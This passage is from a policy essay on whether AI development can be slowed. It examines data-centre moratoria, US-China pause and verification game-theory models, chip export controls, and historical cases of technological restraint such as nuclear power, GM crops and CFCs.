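About 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre near them, according to a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite. A similar share think AI is moving too fast, but opponents of data centres have been much better at turning opinion into policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

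Olson's theory helps to explain the difference. Suppose 50 households near a proposed site each fear that their home will lose $20,000 in value. That is a thousand times the $20 each citizen stood to lose in the earlier lobbying example. Giving $100 to the campaign makes sense for a household if it improves the odds of winning by half a percentage point. The neighbours can also meet in someone's kitchen, and they know which council members to call. Someone worried about superintelligence may have far more to lose, but shares that danger with everyone else and has no obvious local official to complain to.

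A few votes can also decide the outcome. The Memphis city council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then approved a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. Developers usually need permission to build, so opponents can win by persuading a council to refuse, whereas people who want to slow the training of new models need legislators to pass a new law.

Communities can refuse data centres most easily when they have little to lose. Boise had no applications for "mega data centers" when it approved its moratorium on them in November 2026, so it gave up no expected tax revenue. Chang (2026) reports in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that some other communities paused projects partly to negotiate benefits.

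### One project outside Tucson

A dispute in Arizona shows how much a refusal can achieve. In 2025 the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed Project Blue, a group of data centres on 290 acres of county land near Tucson. Supporters promised about 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent jobs and about $250 million in taxes over ten years. In June, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell and rezone the land. The plan still needed the city of Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water.

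Residents packed public meetings to object to the project's use of water and power in a desert. On 6 August the city council unanimously refused the annexation. The opposition did not stop the project, but it led the developer, Beale, to change the design to one that would use hardly any water for cooling. Beale still had the county's approval and went ahead without the city. In December, state regulators approved its contract for power with the local electric utility.

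Pima County later became more cautious, and in September 2026 it narrowly approved a 120-day pause on data-centre projects (Cree, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*, 2026).

### What the moratoria stop

Most moratoria give officials time to write rules, and they vary considerably:

| Place | What it pauses | How long |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | State environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes an impact study, probably about a year |
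| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building permits for new or larger data centres | Until 30 June 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | New data centres | 135 days |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Data-centre applications | Four months from August 2026 |

Permanent bans are rarer, but Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first in September, according to Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*.

New York's moratorium, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July 2026, was the first to cover a whole state. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no fixed deadline. The order does not affect local permits, and it exempts projects whose state applications were already complete and facilities mainly for medicine, education, research or manufacturing, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. Maine's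 legislators had approved a statewide moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

### Does this slow AI?

Estimates of the disruption differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter. Some of the delayed projects may still open, a little late or on another site. SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria and checked their effects project by project. It expects them to delay only three projects, totalling 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoria covered the wrong site or permit, or came at the wrong time.

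The delayed 2.3 gigawatts equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open in 2027. Both organisations sell research on the industry, but SemiAnalysis's method is better suited to measuring the effect on AI because SemiAnalysis assesses whether each project will be late. But its estimate leaves out a pause on permits by Texas's environmental regulator, which could matter much more because developers have announced so many projects there.

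Local opposition is only one reason data centres are late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity due that year might be delayed, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. Sightline cited power shortages and permit problems as well as organised opposition. A one-year moratorium may not delay a project that would have waited two years for a grid connection anyway.

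Companies that can't build in one place can often build in another, sometimes in a different country. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while many new facilities are going to rural areas (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, over the next few years many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Moving a data centre doesn't necessarily protect the residents who objected to it. If a town in PJM's region turns one away and the company builds in the next county, the town avoids the noise but loses the tax revenue, and its residents still pay the higher capacity price.

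Some companies generate their own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre, and neighbours complained about the pollution. Generating power on site may spare other customers some of the cost of the grid, as in the Texas model, but it makes the data centre worse for people living nearby. Long waits for turbines also limit how many companies can do it.

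Restrictions can benefit companies that already have sites, much as the logging closures raised Weyerhaeuser's profits. In New York, a developer with a complete application in July 2026 could carry on, while a competitor that applied a month later had to wait. Large companies with many sites can also move work between sites more easily than a start-up that planned to rent space in one building.

Even a shortage of data centres might not slow the development of the most capable models by much. A company with 10% less compute than it wanted could still train its next model as planned by serving fewer customers or charging them more. A shortage would affect training more if it lasted for years and covered most of the places where companies could build. Few states seem ready to restrict construction that much. Most had at least one local moratorium by August 2026, but governors and state legislators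 were hesitant to follow New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

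## Can a government slow its own industry while rivals advance?

If one country slows its AI companies, companies in another country may build the next model first. When campaigners called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" by stopping alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the article, which mentioned that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly a rival could catch up and whether it might agree to slow down too.

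### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins." But the government has stopped American models when it saw a threat to security, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In June it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had no AI safety law to use, so it relied on export-control law.

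When Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's more cautious tone is weak evidence of what China would accept. A country that is behind in AI gains when the country ahead slows down, so it has a reason to recommend caution whether or not it fears AI. A Chinese offer to freeze both countries' best models would be stronger evidence, because it would leave China behind.

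### How long can a leader afford to wait?

Followers read the leader's papers, adapt models whose weights other developers have published, and train their own models on answers from the leader's models. They also hire people who know the leader's methods, and some steal those methods. This spread of knowledge, called diffusion, helps a follower keep up, but it also means the follower will slow down if the leader stops producing anything new to copy.

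Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could halt before a follower caught up. Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a month and the follower is six months, or 60 points, behind. The follower also gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from copying. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less to copy. Copying adds 8 points a month when the gap is 60 but only 4 when it is 30. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. If all its progress came from its own research, it would need only six. The general formula is

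*T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),*

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, about 13% here.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. In this example, the follower would never overtake a leader that still gained 2 points a month, a fifth of its old speed. But the lead would shrink towards zero, and the leader would have little time to react if the follower found a way to go faster.

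The 12 months is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress really comes from copying. The AI Futures Project suggested both the size of the lead and the catch-up time, and Gan calculated how much copying they imply. In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the simpler version, the share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

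Gan's follower also does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, which seems low for China. A follower six months behind that had as much compute as the leader and copied nothing would catch up in 4.4 months. The objection to slowing alone is therefore much stronger when the rival has plenty of chips and good researchers than when it mostly copies.

### Why slowing alone can backfire

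When the leading country slows down, the world may be in more danger if the follower is less careful. The model used here, like Gan's model of competing labs, ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists. It assumes that the follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| What the leader does | If the first country to finish ends the danger from both | If each country stays dangerous until it finishes |
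|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

With no follower in the model, the risk ceiling reduces the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, as its supporters want. But it slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries have very dangerous AI models instead of one. A pause at the beginning works better because the follower's AI models are still fairly weak.

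This result complicates the AI Futures Project's preference for a limit on risk rather than a fixed compute share. When a foreign rival is racing, the project's compute rule (third row) does much better than the ceiling in the first column.

The benefit of a 12-month pause depends heavily on which column is right. Gan's main results assume that the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If it can't, the pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. The leader's 75% risk is again the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, so the table is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a catastrophe.

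### Slowing the rival with chip controls

A government can also gain time by slowing its rival. If chip controls made the follower's own research 25% slower, Gan's model would give the leader 13.5 months instead of 12. If AI companies guarded their methods well enough to halve the rate of copying, the leader would have 14.9 months. Security gains more time here partly because Gan assumes a larger cut. Slowing either the follower's research or its copying by 10% adds roughly 0.6 months.

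The United States does not let Nvidia sell its best AI chips to China. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese companies have been able to rent American chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to close this gap. The rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their users, and it requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

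Chipmakers oppose export controls because they lose customers, and they lose the most when they can make enough chips to meet demand. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000 in the United States or $35,000 in China. If the manufacturer cannot make enough chips for everyone, a ban on exports to China costs it $5,000, because it sells the chip to an American company instead. If it can make enough for buyers in both countries, the ban costs it the full $25,000 profit on the Chinese sale.

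Chipmakers also have reason to fear new competitors. An export ban reserves the Chinese market for Chinese chip designers, much as import quotas protected American oil refiners. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. If so, relaxing the controls might not bring back many sales.

American AI developers gain from the controls because they face less competition for chips and from Chinese models. Amodei's support for controls is therefore consistent with both concern about security and Anthropic's commercial interest. Chinese AI developers face higher costs or slower research. If the controls make Americans safer, the benefit is spread over the whole country, so under Olson's theory we would expect chipmakers to lobby harder than the public.

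Chipmakers have lobbied hard against export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes a campaign by the company's general counsel, who sources said spoke with government officials several times a day. Nvidia and its competitor AMD also asked the administration to remove or soften chip limits in the annual defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

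The issue became much more visible in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Huang returned within weeks, after Trump vouched for him, but that legislators from both parties wanted tighter limits. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes several bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their processors to prevent smuggling.

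Diplomacy can also weaken controls. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed its restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A president who wants to extend it therefore has a reason to enforce the controls gently. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls and also seek a safety agreement with China. The controls would give the United States more time to respond to cheating, but they could make China less willing to sign.

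### How long could a joint pause hold?

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 36 months with continued safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%, if the first country to finish ends the danger from both. But each government could gain by continuing in secret. Like the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each will hold back only if the other would notice and respond. Gan gives each country these scores:

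| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and score 1.0 instead of 2.5. Now suppose they pay for monitoring, and a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme. A cheat then scores 1.0 if the other country catches it in time and 3.2 if not. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches

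*(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.*

"In time" means before the secret programme overtakes the other country's frozen models. If inspectors have less time, they must search more intensively to have a 32% chance of success, which costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspections, because that is how much it gains from a joint pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to overtake | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
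|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

The time to respond shrinks because the pause stops capability research but not the construction of data centres, which still serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years, each country would have 16 times as much compute, and the follower's own research in a secret programme would go four times as fast as at the start. The leader's models would not have changed, so the follower would match them sooner, though a comparison of the two countries' public models would not show this.

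It follows that the time to respond would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips. That would be much harder to negotiate, because chipmakers and data-centre owners would lose the growth that an ordinary pause lets them keep. Other changes to Gan's example also matter:

| Change | How long the joint pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
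| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| Inspectors verify that both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause is safe from cheating until almost its planned end. After 31.8 months, a cheater could no longer overtake its rivals before the scheduled restart at month 36.

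These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the monitoring cost and the scores for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of the technology. The scores also assume that a race is only 40% likely to end in catastrophe. If that likelihood were 80%, as in the simulation, an agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

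Gan also treats overtaking the frozen models as a victory. In the simulation, however, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first, at month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because it let a country break into its rival's military networks. Otherwise, the pause could last longer.

Real governments might also demand a better chance of catching cheaters. A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To keep a cheater's chance of success below 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Gan's monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which the political scientists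 Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue is why arms control is rare.

### Could self-interest be enough?

Roussel and colleagues argued in May 2026 that cheating on a pause may not be tempting, contrary to Gan's assumption. In their model, each of two countries either races to superintelligence or pauses to make its work safe. If a country that races wins, both countries face a 15% chance of disaster. Pausing removes that risk but makes the country less likely to win.

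Suppose the countries are equally capable, winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 68% under the paper's middle assumption about technological uncertainty. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, what the countries do depends on how bad a disaster would be:

| Loss from a disaster | Result |
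|---|---|
| Below 0.76 | Both race |
| 0.76 to 2.17 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 2.17 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

When one country is ahead, it may pause while the follower races. This happens, for example, if the leader would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice and the harm from a disaster is set at 1.2. The leader has a good chance of winning safely, while the follower needs to take risks to improve its odds. The follower would join the pause only if it put the harm at 1.57 or more.

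Most people would regard human extinction as much more than twice as bad as winning is good, so this model makes a moratorium look achievable. But it assumes an unusually attractive pause, which removes all danger and still leaves one of the countries with superintelligence. Each country also chooses only once, so neither can promise to pause and then cheat. The temptation to race would grow if the countries were surer of what superintelligence required, and the thresholds of 0.76 and 2.17 would rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

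Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more damaging. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump has since revoked Biden's order and called the danger a hoax. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

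Much of the disagreement with Gan is about how dangerous a secret programme would be for the country running it. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. If both governments believed the risk was 34% or more, neither would do better by cheating than by keeping the agreement, even without inspectors. Each would still need to trust that the other believed this too. Evidence that persuades both governments of the danger could therefore partly replace inspections.

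### What smaller countries can do

A country with no frontier developer loses little by slowing its own AI industry, but doing so does not slow the frontier. Such a country has more influence if frontier developers need something it supplies. American legislators want allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Companies in those countries would lose sales, while much of the benefit would go to American AI developers.

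Countries that host data centres are in a different position. Malaysia's government says it welcomes investment in data centres but will not let companies use the country to evade export controls. It is investigating whether companies have re-exported chips from Malaysia. The new American licences could delay even Malaysian projects with no Chinese customers.

These countries would also matter to a joint pause. If a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia to get round export controls, a government could do the same to hide a training programme. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need inspections in countries that did not negotiate it.

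### What anyone has promised so far

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a joint pause. In Gan's summary, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. Research would be open to scrutiny.

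Plan A would pause at a much higher level of capability, so Gan's 18.9-month figure does not apply to it directly. But a five-year pause would face the same problem. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would double ten times before the restart. Plan A would probably need limits on compute or much cheaper inspections to last that long.

Governments have accepted far less than this:

| Arrangement | Who has accepted it | What they have promised | Limit on AI development |
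|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Nobody | Nothing yet | A pause from 2035 to 2040, if adopted |
| Incident channel and AI dialogue, September 2026 | United States and China | To set up the channel and discuss AI's risks and benefits | None |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | To keep humans involved in major military decisions | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

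The US and China agreed to set up the incident channel at a Washington summit that produced no major breakthroughs, and China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the first country's government could still use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But each government decides what to report, so neither can use the channel to uncover a secret programme in the other country.

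Signatories of the Paris Call include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

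## When has a technology been slowed before, and what made it possible?

No government has yet accepted a limit on AI, but governments, companies and crowds have slowed other technologies.

### Threshing machines in England

In the early nineteenth century, farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking these machines, and the unrest spread under the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

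Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes where Caprettini and Voth found threshing machines and in 13.6% of the others. This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. The economists therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots, but they had seen no more unrest than other parishes before 1830.

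By this method, each extra machine in the records led to about 6.5 more riots. The effect of each actual machine was probably much smaller, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had a newspaper advertisement that mentioned one. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work.

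Most labourers could not vote, so the only way they could block the machines was to frighten farmers. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. The riots may still have slowed the spread of machines for a time. Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an earlier version of the study, tracks the adoption of threshing and mowing machines from 1832 to 1853. It finds that parishes where rioters had broken machines adopted about 30% fewer than parishes at an average distance from the attacks. The published article leaves this result out of its main text, so the result deserves less weight than the finding about the causes of the riots. Machine threshing eventually became normal throughout England.

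### Nuclear power in the United States and France

American orders for nuclear reactors fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and construction costs had more than doubled, partly because of stricter safety rules. This decline came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people think stopped the growth of American nuclear power. Hultman and Koomey (2013) find that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The Wilson Quarterly counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before it and 61 more by the mid-1980s, a similar yearly rate.

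The accident did change public opinion. Just before it, 53% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 29% were opposed. Afterwards, a majority was opposed for the first time. The accident also gave local authorities a reason to refuse to cooperate. Suffolk County, on Long Island, would not take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, which its owner abandoned when it was 90% complete, according to Ebinger (2016).

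American utilities could stop ordering reactors because they could burn coal instead, and they placed no new orders for about 30 years. But they finished many of the reactors they had started, so nuclear power's share of electricity kept rising and reached 20% for the first time in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power See It Nearing a Point* reports.

France had much less coal, and it was importing most of its oil when prices soared in 1973. The following March its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to build reactors quickly. The state owned the utility, which ordered standard designs from one manufacturer, and local councils had no power to block the reactors. A protester died in clashes with police at the Creys-Malville site in 1977, but construction continued. Nuclear power grew from about 8% of French electricity in the early 1970s to about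 75% in 1990.

High costs later slowed French construction more than protesters had. The official cost of the Flamanville 3 reactor quadrupled to €12,600 per kilowatt, according to *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables* (2023). Italian opponents could block nuclear power through a referendum, which French opponents could not. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, almost 80% of Italian voters rejected laws that supported nuclear building, and Italy later closed its plants, according to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017).

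### Genetically modified crops in Europe

American genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef. Shoppers had little trust in food regulators and little to gain from the new crops, which mainly made weeds and insects cheaper for farmers to control. The European Union stopped approving GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, where 26 were enough to block a decision.

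Approvals resumed in 2004, and two years later the World Trade Organization ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. But EU farming hardly changed. Since 2015 the EU has let each member state ban GM cultivation on its own land, and more than half have done so. In 2019, farmers grew about 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide but only 112,000 in the EU, nearly all of them in Spain.

Seed companies lost the most from Europe's restrictions on GM crops. European farmers could keep using ordinary seed, and livestock farmers could still import GM soya for feed. Europe therefore restricted growing GM crops much more than using them.

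### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries later made it a crime. The United States never passed a federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Yet nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

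Few people lost from this restraint, and they were mainly infertile couples who had no other way to have a genetically related child. Cloning was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) also met strong moral opposition before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but it worked, many couples wanted it, and more than ten million children have now been born through it.

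### Ozone and DuPont's change of mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

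The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, opposed wider limits on the chemicals until 1986 and then supported them. It had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s but still helped to organise the industry against new limits in 1980 (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It then stopped funding research on the replacements, because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were legal. In 1988, company officials still said that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). This history counts against the popular explanation that DuPont changed its position because it already had substitutes to sell.

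To check whether the industry had been hiding a breakthrough, Dugoua counted American patents that mentioned 14 likely substitutes. Patenting was flat before governments signed the treaty in 1987 and rose gradually afterwards. If companies had been holding back finished work, it should have jumped as soon as the treaty was signed. Compared with similar chemicals unrelated to ozone, patenting rose by about 400%, or by 135% under a more cautious method. Most of the work on substitutes therefore came after the treaty.

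Expected regulation explains the change in 1986 much better. After the discovery of the ozone hole, US officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere, and industry representatives thought strict American rules were inevitable. DuPont preferred a weaker international limit that would also bind its European competitors. Those competitors had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the United States banned that use in 1978, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. CFCs were no longer very profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face fewer competitors.

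The science mainly explains the timing of DuPont's next step. In March 1988, its chairman said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, the company promised to stop making CFCs because new measurements had shown ozone falling by up to 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe (the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). A DuPont official later testified that nobody had discussed money that week. This may be true, but managers had worked out the commercial consequences two years earlier. The science also made regulation more likely, so the scientific and commercial causes are hard to separate completely.

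The Montreal Protocol lasted partly because its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so buyers barely noticed the cost of replacing them. In 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

### Which conditions recur?

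| Case | Who lost from the technology | Who lost from slowing it | Who could stop it | Substitute | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Farm labourers | Farmers | Rioters, by threatening farmers | Threshing by hand | Perhaps two decades, in some parishes |
| Nuclear power, United States | Neighbours at risk; customers who paid for overruns | Reactor makers; people breathing coal smoke | Utilities, regulators, some local authorities | Coal, later gas | About 30 years without new orders |
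| Nuclear power, France | Neighbours at risk | The state utility and its suppliers | The national government, which wanted reactors | Mostly imported fuel | Hardly any until costs rose |
| GM crops, EU | Organic farmers who feared contamination | Seed companies, some farmers | A minority of national governments | Ordinary seed | Six years for approvals; still in force for most cultivation |
| CFCs | Everyone exposed to more ultraviolet light | Small producers, owners of old equipment | Governments and a few large producers | Chemicals still in development | Since 1987 |
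| Human cloning | Children and mothers at medical risk | Some infertile couples | Legislatures, funders, medical regulators | IVF, donors, adoption | Since 1997 |

Restraint lasted longest where a technology depended on a few institutions or companies and someone there was willing to refuse. GM seed needed approval, cloning needed a clinic, and a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American and French cases show how much this matters, since many groups could veto the same technology in the United States and almost none could in France.

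People who gave up the technology also had a tolerable alternative. The CFC case shows that it did not have to be ready, but someone had to expect to profit from developing it. DuPont joined environmental campaigners in a coalition of the kind Yandle described. Farm labourers in 1830 had no such ally, and they had little reason to trust a promise that farmers would share the savings from a machine.

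Countries that held back also lost little to those that didn't. A government gains no obvious power from cloning its citizens, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules reduced the benefits of staying out of the treaty.

Frightening events seem to matter less than people often assume. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and France kept building them after it.

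These conditions are less certain than they look in the table, because people choose such cases knowing that restraint happened in most of them. Suppose 100 technologies met serious opposition and society slowed ten of them, each after a frightening event. If 45 of the other 90 also had a frightening event, restraint followed in only 10 of 55 cases, or 18%. Someone who studied only the ten successes would think that frightening events always lead to restraint. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery from 1811, and the opponents of IVF are among those who failed to slow a technology.

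The historical record can also make restraint look rarer than it was. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and forget the ones nobody built. He lists dozens of abandoned projects, including nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons. But governments dropped some of these because they were expensive or worked badly, which is little evidence of whether they would give up something useful. Grace offers stronger examples, such as an American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

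### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched xAI in July.

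The letter lacked most of the conditions found in the successful cases. Few of its signatories controlled a frontier lab, the labs had no way to check on one another, and a lab that kept training faced no penalty. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with signatories, found that they disagreed about the main risks, the solutions and the letter itself, though nearly all wanted the field to slow down and think.

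A voluntary pause can work, however. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The pause lasted about as long as the one requested in the 2023 letter. But only a few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of them depended on public money, and none had a product to sell.

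We cannot tell from one failed letter which missing condition mattered most. Perhaps too few people in 2023 thought the danger was close, but that was probably not the only obstacle. By September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, and the accord that followed still contained no limit.

### How AI differs

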